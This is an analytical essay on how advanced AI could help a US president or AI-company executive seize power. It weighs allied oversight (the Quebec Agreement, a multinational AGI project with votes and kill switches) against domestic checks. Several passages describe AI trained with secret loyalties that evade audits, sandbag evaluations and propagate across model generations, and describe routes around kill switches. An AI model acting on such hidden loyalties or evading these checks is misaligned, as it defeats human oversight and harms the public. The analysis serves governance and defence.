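# Allied Oversight and Domestic American Checks Against AI-Enabled Power Concentration

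## How AI could help a president or a company take power, and what a safeguard must survive

AI-enabled power concentration means one person or a small group using advanced AI to gain lasting control of a state. In the United States, the people best placed to attempt it would be the president, who commands the federal government's departments, agencies and armed forces, and the head of a leading AI company, whose engineers build systems that those departments and armed forces increasingly use.

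In an AI-enabled seizure of power, AI systems may work exactly as intended, but for someone with no right to the power they deliver. Much other work on catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems that escape human control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, describes the danger of such seizures at length. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Writers on the subject often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

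### Why taking power has needed many people

In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In a self-coup, a sitting head of government takes powers the constitution does not give them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups succeed. Soldiers do not want to kill their countrymen or each other, so in a crisis most of them want to join whichever side will win, and each has to guess what the others will do. Before a coup, even soldiers who despise the government obey it because they expect their colleagues to arrest a plotter. The plotter has to make them expect the coup to succeed instead. He captures the radio station, announces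 that the senior generals are with him and occupies a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts him, soldiers start to believe him and take his side, and the support he claimed becomes real.

A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because the plotter needs the rest of the army only to stand aside. That need helps protect a country like the United States. American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a plotter would struggle to persuade any of them that he had already won.

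Besides soldiers, someone who seizes power needs officials, engineers, tax collectors and a working economy to rule, and the people who do this work can resist by doing it slowly. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced so much discontent across society that it eventually handed power back.

A self-coup is slower than a classic coup and needs less force. The leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and changes the law gradually. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though it would be hard to date the change. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and civilian control of the military, cites political scientists who find that democracies now erode more often this way than through classic coups. But a president attempting a self-coup still needs people to carry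 out orders, and those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

Advanced AI could remove the need for most of these people. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers, and AI agents the work of officials. AI that can do AI research could replace the scientists who would otherwise notice what their employer was building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, assuming each copy computes as efficiently as a brain.

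A plotter could take power without a fully automated military. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough if 10% of the military's machines were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a confused crisis. In January 2026, the US Department of War published a strategy that officials describe as leading to an "AI-first" military, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

### Three risk factors

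Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three things that would make a seizure of power easier: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without any plot. In one example, a government facing a foreign threat buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state plausibly argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

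Davidson thinks the framers of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army. But the text doesn't mention robots, and he is not confident that, as written, it would forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system behaves normally and passes its tests until it has a chance to act on the loyalty. The most likely culprit is someone senior inside an AI company, and the danger is that the loyalty could spread. Once a company's AI systems do its research, a chief executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. Eventually, a compromised system could be designing or running weapons. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that any deception developers could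 then train into AI would be basic and easy to discover. That judgement now looks outdated, because Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small models a loyalty to one politician, and black-box tests mostly failed to detect it.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. This can happen across the industry if rising costs drive out competitors or a government merges the companies' projects into one. It can also happen inside a company if automation leaves a handful of executives in charge of an AI workforce. Those few would have superhuman help with strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker systems, and they could use it to outmanoeuvre the institutions meant to restrain them.

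Mild forms of exclusive access already exist. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model would let a smaller coalition cause targeted disruption. Forethought's policy paper reports that, under a recent executive order, parts of the US government get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead matters little now, but it would matter a great deal if AI research were automated.

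The three factors reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI researchers make secret loyalties easier to insert, and exclusive access makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find. A leader with the best AI adviser can also ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

### A president moves, a company moves, or both do

Davidson described on the AXRP podcast how a president could take power. In his scenario, tension with China rises and the armed forces rush to field AI-controlled drones and robots. The president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, as military equipment always has. People object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has loyal supporters and a record of punishing critics, and he gets his way. He then begins to ignore the checks on his power. He has the drones clear protesters from the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to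 do, and uses AI systems to replace officials who resist. The plan doesn't require shooting anyone, and it is obvious enough that the president doesn't need a superhuman strategist.

Suppose the chief executive of the leading AI company wants to take power. The company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that do as they are told. He privately instructs these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Outside auditors, working with weaker tools, find nothing. The military buys the model and uses it to design and run its weapons. When he chooses to act, enough of those weapons obey him for the takeover to succeed, and the rest stay idle.

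The company's route looks harder because a chief executive has to keep the AI's hidden loyalty secret for years, whereas the president acts openly and claims a right to do each thing he does. In that time, somebody might find the training records, or invent a better test and run it on a stored copy of the old model. Weapons are also likely to run on hundreds of different specialised systems, and Davidson doubts that anyone can say in advance whether one loyalty could be built into all of them.

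A company trying to take power would also have to overcome the state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government starts with far more armed force than any company, can watch what the company does, and can take it over if it grows too powerful. That assumes the government sees the danger in time. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, and he thinks a laboratory that reached superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new kinds of weapons to seize power.

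A president and a company could also act together. The president would bring legal authority, official secrecy and command of the army, and the company would bring its best models without the usual restrictions. The company might do so under pressure, since Davidson expects that a few competing companies would be in a weak bargaining position if the executive demanded unrestricted systems. This is the hardest case to guard against, because it removes two of the main obstacles to a takeover, which are that the government would raid a company trying to seize power and that a company might refuse to help a president do so.

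### How soon, and how concentrated

Many leaders of AI laboratories expect larger models to keep bringing steady gains. Segal writes that this could lead to superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

How powerful the leading project becomes depends on how fast AI progresses, how long rapid progress lasts, and how far the project can go without outside suppliers. Forethought's note on world government says that nobody knows the answer to any of these three questions. If progress is slow and rivals catch up within months, exclusive access gives the project little advantage, and courts and legislatures have time to react. A fast surge concentrated in one project would leave them very little time.

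On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He gave each of two necessary steps a roughly 40% chance, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a coup could come through either the president or a company. The estimate shows little beyond the fact that he takes the risk seriously.

### The safeguards on offer

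Proposals for preventing a seizure of power differ in where they place the safeguard. Allied oversight gives friendly governments formal rights to see, vote on or stop what an American AI project does. Britain once held such a right over the American atomic bomb, and a detailed proposal for an international AGI project would give allies votes.

Domestic checks rest on people and institutions under US jurisdiction:

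- Congress, which oversees the executive's secret military programmes
- the courts
- competition between several AI companies
- split custody of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), so that nobody can unlock them unless a set number of separate holders agree
- whistleblowers and outside evaluators inside the companies
- refusal by the soldiers and officials who receive the orders, or by AI trained to refuse unlawful ones

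Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want both domestic and allied oversight. They would rather not see American AI development merged into a single project unless other risks make it necessary. If it is merged, they want the project overseen by legislative committees, by courts, "and ideally by allied nations". They say little about how allies would oversee it, beyond suggesting agreements like the one Britain had, or support for AI development and chip supply in several countries. Forethought's note on world government gives the reason for involving allies: if one government in a joint project turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

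Rulers have long divided their armed forces into rival bodies to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this idea to computing and adds the condition that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery. A safeguard that depends on the company resisting the president, or the president restraining the company, does not meet that condition when the two are partners.

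### Four questions for any safeguard

Comparing a wartime treaty with a lock on a computer file takes some common measure. Four questions provide one.

- Who can switch it off? US rules on autonomous weapons rest on a single Department of Defense directive, which, as Forethought's policy paper points out, the department could rescind at any time. Repealing a statute takes Congress. Changing a contract takes the other party's consent, while a company's internal policy may last only as long as its chief executive likes it.
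- Who physically holds what matters? Whoever has the model weights and enough chips can run the model, whatever anybody else has voted. The same goes for data centres and weapons. Holding something the project cannot do without is also a source of strength, and countries that make parts of the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold them.
- What does the overseer know, and when? Military and intelligence work is often secret, and government contracts often require the AI company to keep no record of how officials use its models. Companies, for their part, use new models internally for months before release. A secretly loyal model could even underperform on purpose when outsiders measure its abilities.
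- What can the overseer do in time? Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect an AI system to do a month's or a year's worth of thinking in a day. Hadshar, whom the writer Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes, doubts that checks and balances which evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI speed. A court that rules after eight months may rule correctly and too late.

### Would a determined leader not just remove it?

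An obvious objection to designing safeguards is that someone powerful enough to seize a state is powerful enough to abolish a committee, dismiss an inspector or abandon a treaty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that there is "a real risk" of this, but give two main replies.

Removing a safeguard takes time and loses a leader allies. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and cancelling transparency rules or shared decision-making takes power or information away from other powerful people, who may fight to keep it. Much depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. A leader has a respectable excuse to scrap a security measure that slows researchers down, but trying to scrap one that imposes almost no burden looks suspicious.

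Their other reply is that many potential usurpers are opportunists who do not set out to seize power but might do so if they found themselves with the means. A safeguard that denies them an easy opportunity may prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get past it.

Both replies work better against a company than against a president. A chief executive who starts dismantling security controls has to explain it to employees, a board and a government, and has a lot to lose if caught. A president can often remove a restraint openly, with a legal argument and his party's support. He may not even need to remove it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *AI-enabled coups*, suggested that leaders worried about this danger might "mitigate" it by putting their own allies in charge of supervising the laboratories, though the commenter did not endorse so cynical a view. The supervising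 office would keep its powers but answer to the person it was supposed to watch.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also hope for an early, broad agreement that no small group should be able to take power. While nobody knows who will be in a position to try, even powerful people have a reason to join. That reason weakens once a particular president or chief executive realizes that they could do it.

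## The Quebec Agreement: Britain's right of consent over the American atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, promised that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain exercised its right of consent once, in July 1945, when it agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and gave the right up in January 1948. The agreement is the obvious precedent for giving allies a say over American AI, and government records show fairly clearly how it worked and why it ended.

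### How Britain got a say

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build a bomb. That October Roosevelt suggested running the two countries' projects jointly, but the British kept theirs separate. By the end of 1942 the American project had overtaken the British one. Its scientific leaders, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought they could manage without British help, and the Americans stopped sharing information. British officials estimated that building a bomb alone would require, among other things, about 20,000 workers and up to five years for a reactor in Canada, and they advised trying again for a partnership.

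The State Department's *List of papers* from the Quebec conference traces Churchill's bargaining with Roosevelt. Churchill pressed Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins in June 1943 and Roosevelt himself in July. Hopkins advised Roosevelt to keep a commitment he had already made to Churchill, and Roosevelt told Bush the same day to resume the exchange. Ten days later Conant was still arguing against sharing everything. The agreement rested on a promise between two leaders, and some of the officials who had to carry it out disliked it.

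### What Roosevelt and Churchill signed

The two men signed on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), uses the British code name for the work, Tube Alloys, and has five articles:

- Neither country will use the weapon against the other.
- Neither will use it against third parties "without each other's consent".
- Neither will give third parties information about it unless both agree.
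- Because the United States is bearing most of the cost, the President will set the terms on which Britain shares in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington will oversee the joint work.

The committee had three American members (Bush, Conant and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson), two British and one Canadian. It agreed the programme of work in the two countries, kept every part of the project under review, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. It worked "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the agreement contains no voting rule. Consent to using the bomb was a matter for the governments themselves, but the agreement does not specify who should give that consent, how quickly, or what would follow if one side used the bomb without it.

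Committee members and their immediate advisers could exchange everything they knew. Scientists working on the same problem in the two countries could also share their research. But Britain would get information about the design and operation of large plants only when the committee approved it, case by case. This restriction became important after the war, when Britain wanted to build its own plants.

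### Britain says yes

Britain gave its consent at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, about a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson stating that his government "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan". Wilson added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Harry Truman when they met in Berlin. The committee took note. Later in the meeting, Stimson explained what he had advised Truman to tell Stalin.

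Formally, Britain could have refused. American officials took care to record its consent, which suggests that they still considered the clause binding during the war.

Britain was unlikely to refuse. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park the previous September that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Britain was also at war with Japan and had good reason to want a quick victory. Stimson spoke at the July meeting as if the Americans would probably use the bomb within weeks of the talks with Stalin. The published extracts record no British conditions and no British questions about targets. If Churchill had refused, the United States would still have controlled the bombs, the aircraft and the crews. Britain never tried to use the clause to stop something the United States wanted to do, so nobody knows whether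 it would have worked.

### The partnership breaks down

Roosevelt and Churchill had also promised at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible for the bomb had no authenticated copy of this promise, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

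In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. American and British officials then tried to replace the Quebec Agreement but failed. Arneson explains why in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that, under the United Nations Charter, the governments might have to register a revised agreement with the UN, which could make it public.

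Attlee protested that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was entitled to American help with its new ones. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build plants, and that he had not signed on that understanding.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which tightly restricted the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country. Most of the legislators who voted for it did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed. In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in London felt the United States had not kept the secret promises the late President Roosevelt had made at Quebec and Hyde Park. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947) records the ambassador's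 reply that American legislation bound his government.

The Act dealt with information and left the consent clause alone. That clause came to an end because two senators found out about it.

### Vandenberg and Hickenlooper

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. Two of its members, the Republican senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were "very disturbed" by the consent clause and pressed the State Department to get rid of it, according to a later memorandum in the department's files.

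In November 1947 the senators met Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense. Lovett explained that the consent clause came partly from a British fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Lovett then told the senators the State Department meant to scrap the clause, get most of Britain's uranium moved to Canada and find more ore. Vandenberg approved, and added that if this failed, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

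This was a serious threat, because Britain was in a financial crisis and Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American programme to aid European recovery. Lovett did not want to make aid conditional on uranium. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he argued that no British government would surrender something so valuable for a sum that would do little to relieve its financial problems, and that Europeans would resent the demand. But he wanted the talks finished before Congress began its debate. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947), he asked the Secretary of State, George Marshall, to explain the hurry to Bevin. The United States made no formal threat, but it wanted the British to know that Congress was paying attention to the issue.

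### The bargain of January 1948

The talks opened in Washington on 10 December 1947. When a British member of the committee asked what would happen to the wartime agreements, Lovett said he would like to get them "out of the way", except for the parts that were still useful. On 7 January 1948 the three governments recorded their new arrangement in the minutes of a committee meeting and called it a modus vivendi, a working arrangement short of a treaty. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right of consent.

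Britain gave up much more than the consent clause. Its negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any of Britain's 3,200 tons of uranium, but they went home to consult halfway through the talks and returned ready to give up most of it. The United States also got the Belgian Congo's entire uranium output for two years. Until then, the two countries had split that ore and other new ore equally. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the exchange of information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor".

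In return, Britain got technical cooperation in nine areas, including a type of power reactor and the detection of distant nuclear explosions. It also kept enough uranium for its current projects. When American officials learned that the British were making plutonium for weapons, the general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission assured his colleagues that the planned British share already covered every part of the British programme. The end of the Quebec Agreement also ended the President's right to set terms for Britain's commercial use of atomic energy. Britain had given up its right of consent over the American bomb in exchange for some help with its own programme, which may have been what it wanted most.

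The help was limited. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* records that in July 1948 the American members of the committee agreed not to propose any new areas of cooperation. At the same meeting, Lovett said the United States had achieved its aims on raw materials "most handsomely".

### Does a foreign veto last only while the stronger partner needs the weaker?

The wartime history fits this rule well. The Americans shared information when British scientists were useful and stopped when they thought they could do without them. By 1947 the Americans had the bomb and the factories.

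But the Americans still needed Britain for uranium. They were running short while ore piled up in Britain, and they wanted British help in negotiating with South Africa. Britain lost the clause anyway, so American need was not enough to protect it.

But Britain needed the United States far more. It wanted dollars and technical information, and its security depended partly on American bombs, so withholding the ore would have weakened its own defence. Lovett's team argued bluntly that nobody in the Western world could feel safe if a shortage of uranium held back American bomb production.

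Britain could not count on Canada either. In 1946 Attlee urged Mackenzie King to take a strong line on what the Americans had promised (Acheson, 1946, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*). But that spring the Canadian member of the committee sided with the Americans on whether a new arrangement would have to go to the UN. In the 1948 talks the Canadians sat on the British side of the table and, according to Lovett, spoke in favor of the American position in London.

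An ally therefore needs something that the stronger partner cannot easily replace, and must be able to withhold it without serious harm to itself. The allies in the chip supply chain have something to withhold, but many depend on the United States for their defence, as Britain did in 1947.

### Did secrecy kill the clause?

Secrecy weakened the Quebec Agreement. Congress passed a law that conflicted with the agreement without knowing it existed. Senior American officials struggled to find out what their own government had promised, and even Forrestal's memorandum wrongly describes the consent clause as requiring Canada's consent as well as Britain's. A Soviet agent had reported the details to Moscow within about two weeks of the signing, more than three years before the Joint Committee learned of them.

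The British public could not defend the right either. In 1949, over a year after Britain had given up the right, a minister told the House of Commons only that the committee made arrangements "from time to time" and that no formal agreements governed cooperation (Hansard, 1949). Churchill finally read the Quebec text to the Commons in 1954.

But if Roosevelt had asked Congress in 1943, it would probably have refused. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper objected to the clause itself, and might have objected just as strongly had they learned of it four years earlier. The modus vivendi that replaced it was also secret, and Lovett told the Joint Committee that it did not need the Senate's approval. Even so, it lasted. In 1984 the prime minister told Parliament that nobody had ever formally ended it, although later agreements had replaced most of it (Hansard 1984). The leading members of Congress knew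 about this arrangement and liked it. The consent clause ended mainly because the Americans with influence over it did not want it, though secrecy made it easy to abolish.

### The sovereignty objection

Truman came close to restoring the right by accident. In December 1950, with American troops retreating in Korea, Attlee flew to Washington worried that the United States might use the bomb against China. According to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950), Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better.

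Truman's advisers were alarmed. Their briefing paper had recommended "that no commitment be made restricting the action of the U.S.", and Lovett reminded them how the senators had reacted to the Quebec clause. The next day Truman approved weaker language for the public communiqué. The Americans then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

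The advisers had a strong case. American voters choose the person who decides whether to use the country's most dangerous weapon, and they can vote that person out. They have no such power over a British prime minister, who has a duty to put British interests first. Lovett's explanation of the Quebec clause shows that Britain might refuse consent to protect London from reprisals when the United States needed to act. An enemy who knew about the veto could threaten Britain to stop the United States from using the bomb. Roosevelt had also given away part of the nation's power, on behalf of future presidents, without asking Congress, which is a poor way to restrain presidents who have too much power.

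The objection applies more broadly to AI, because a government could use advanced AI every day in tax collection, policing and medicine as well as in war. Allies with a veto over the leading American project might use that veto to win commercial concessions or to slow a competitor. A president who wanted more power could even exploit the veto by telling voters that foreigners were obstructing the leader they had elected.

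The best reply is that Congress could approve the veto openly. Countries often limit their own freedom by treaty, and a limit that American legislators had debated and passed would be an American choice. Congress could restrict the veto to a few acts, such as turning AI-controlled forces on the American public or changing whom those forces obey, so that it didn't affect national defence. It could also set a deadline for the allies' answer. A president who ignored their refusal would then be breaking American law as well as offending allies, which would give judges, officers and engineers their own reason to resist.

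This answers the complaint that nobody voted for the restraint, but it doesn't make the restraint permanent. A later Congress can override a treaty with a new statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. It also assumes that Congress would agree. In 1947 members of Congress were the people who most wanted the veto gone. They thought Americans should decide when to use American weapons, and were not trying to help a president seize power. Many voters would still agree with them.

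### Use abroad and power at home

The Quebec clause covered the use of the bomb against third parties, which in practice meant other countries. It gave Britain no say in how a president governed the United States. A president who used AI to replace officials, watch opponents and ignore the courts would not breach an equivalent clause on AI, because he would not be using it against another country.

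Dropping an atomic bomb is also a single, highly visible act, so there is an obvious moment to ask for consent. A president could use AI to take power through thousands of small decisions inside government computer systems, and allies might not learn of any of them. To be useful, the clause would have to cover things like the training and instructions of AI systems, and allies would need their own people inside the project to check.

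Allies would have a good reason to ask for such rights. Forethought argues that very rapid AI progress could leave one country dominant over all others, so whoever seized power there might end up controlling the rest of the world. A takeover in the United States would then threaten Britain directly. But an ally has a much weaker political claim to a say in how Americans govern themselves than in a war that might get its own cities bombed.

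### Verdict

A right of consent like Britain's would probably not stop a president who tried to use AI to seize power. The right would have to cover domestic use, which the Quebec clause never did, and the president would still control the models and the computers. If Congress approved the right and allied staff worked inside the project, it could provide an early warning and make a takeover plainly illegal, but other people would have to act on the warning.

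The Quebec model offers almost no protection against a company that tries to seize power with AI, because only governments made promises under it. A chief executive who was training a secret loyalty into a model would have no reason to ask for anyone's consent. Proposals to give allies votes and kill switches are meant to provide the physical control that Britain lacked.

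## An international AGI project with allied votes and kill switches

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, sets out a plan and a draft treaty for the United States and eight allies to build AGI together. The Americans would run the project day to day. The allies would get half of its computing power, a way to shut down its data centres, and votes on a few important decisions. The plan is detailed enough to test whether it could withstand a president or a company trying to seize power.

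The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan's TSMC is for now irreplaceable in making advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out because he wants China to be able to join later as an ordinary member.

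Every member would promise not to train very large models outside the project without the project's permission. MacAskill wants this monopoly so that the project has room to slow down at dangerous moments. But it would also give a few people exclusive access to the most capable AI, and he lists concentration of power among his main doubts about the plan. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has grown more hesitant since writing the plan, partly because he now expects progress to speed up less when AI starts to improve itself.

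### The satellite precedent

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Votes depended on telephone traffic, so the Americans began with 60.1% of them. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), required the largest member to win support from partners with at least another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. After 60 days of deadlock over certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

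In 1973 a new Intelsat agreement capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management away from Comsat, the American company that had run the system. The allies' rights in Intelsat expanded, whereas Britain's rights over the atomic bomb had shrunk as American power grew. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States accepted less influence later in return for a quick start and control over the early choices. It also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations on their soil.

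With AGI, the American lead might grow instead, which would make the same trade less attractive. But the United States depends on allies for chips, as it never did for satellites, so the allies would start with more bargaining power.

Intelsat never had to stop a member's leader from seizing power, and nobody could have ruled a country with its satellites. Armed forces built their own classified systems outside Intelsat. A secret military training run would violate MacAskill's treaty, but nobody could respond until someone discovered it. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce promises against a member that had gained a decisive advantage over the others.

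### Who could outvote whom

Most decisions in MacAskill's project would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, how to enforce the treaty, whether to amend it, and what limits to set on the model specification, the developer's written statement of how its AI should behave.

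Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity in the project. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train their own frontier models, would share 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together hold 67%, just over the required two thirds. An American president who lost the support of even one or two of these founders would need votes from the smaller shareholders. If only the founders voted, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 votes, or about 78%, enough to reach two thirds alone.

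The draft treaty supports neither reading exactly. It ties votes to equity but gives companies and individuals no votes. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the 10% held by countries in good standing carries no vote unless they join. The American share of the vote would therefore depend on who bought the 23%.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the vote | Two thirds without any ally? |
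|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | No |
| Founders' shares, plus the 23% if countries buy all of it | 58% | No |
| Founders' shares and the reserved 10%, if companies buy all of the 23% | 68% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only, if companies buy all of the 23% | 78% | Yes |

If the reserved shares carry no votes, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself unless other countries buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale. The treaty invites companies worth over a trillion dollars to invest, so they could easily buy more than half of the shares on sale.

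This makes the six-of-nine rule the allies' main protection. Under it, a president would need five other founders to pass a major decision, and any four could stop him. But the rule appears only in MacAskill's description of the plan. His draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision, but not the founders' separate agreement. Under that text, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. This looks like a drafting error, but allied governments would need to correct it before they signed.

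Even with the six-of-nine rule, the allies could only block decisions. The United States would hold more than a third of the votes on any reading, so nobody could pass a major decision against its wishes. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so if a president broke the agreement, the allies could not outvote him to punish him.

The most useful allied vote is probably the one on the model specification. MacAskill suggests that limits on the specification should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one person or country. A president who wanted AI that put his orders above the law would have to persuade five foreign governments to change those limits. That requirement is a real obstacle to openly loyal AI, and it applies before anyone has given the system weapons or government work.

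The list of major decisions does not include how a government uses a model once the project has deployed it, so a president could use an approved model for policing or tax collection without another allied vote. The draft does include a promise that no country will use AI to persecute people within its own borders, which would protect Americans as well as people in allied countries. But enforcing that promise would be a major decision, so the president could block it.

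### What the kill switches leave open

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could access. MacAskill intends the switches to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. For the same reason, he would split the encrypted weights among the founding countries. The draft treaty includes the division of computing power but omits the kill switches and the split weights.

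MacAskill does not specify whether a single leader could use a kill switch. If one could, a president would have to deter or deceive all eight allies. But any ally could stop the project over a trade dispute, and a hacker could stop it by stealing one government's codes. If six founders had to agree, a president could prevent a shutdown by keeping three of the eight allies on his side.

The switch could either pause the machines or destroy them. If it only paused them, engineers working for whoever holds the building could probably restart them. Destroying them would be much harder to undo, which would make allied leaders more reluctant to do it. The switch must also work after soldiers have occupied the site, when they could cut the cable that carries the signal.

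Making the machines depend on continued permission could get around the cable problem. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews a cryptographically signed certificate. The proposal is meant for smuggled chips, but in a joint project the allies could issue the certificates, so cutting the cable would stop the machines instead of protecting them. An accident or a cyberattack could also stop them, which would be serious if hospitals and power grids relied on them. Belfield also expects such features to need more research before manufacturers can build them into advanced chips.

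MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The Americans might accept that more easily. The allies could punish a president who broke the agreement by destroying their chips, but he would keep every chip the United States owned.

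### If a president seizes the American sites

Suppose the project has built AGI, and a president who is losing in the courts declares an emergency. Once troops occupy the American data centres, he no longer needs the project's votes, and he orders the contractor's engineers to run the models for the executive alone.

The allies would probably find out quickly, since it is hard to occupy several very large buildings in secret. If the switches worked and enough allies agreed to use them, the president would lose the project's American machines. The allies would still have the other half of the machines and could use them to defend their own networks, provided they could unlock the weights.

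But the president would still control a country with many commercial data centres. MacAskill's treaty restricts the training of large models, and his kill switches cover only the project's own sites. If a loyalist had already copied the weights in usable form, the president could run the models on ordinary cloud computers. Drones and other weapons might also carry smaller models, which would keep working after the data centres were shut down.

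A shutdown could still help. A president who had replaced officials with AI would need people again while those people were deciding whether to obey him. Even a few weeks' delay would give Congress, the courts and the armed forces time to respond. If the president had prepared backup machines, the delay might be only a few hours.

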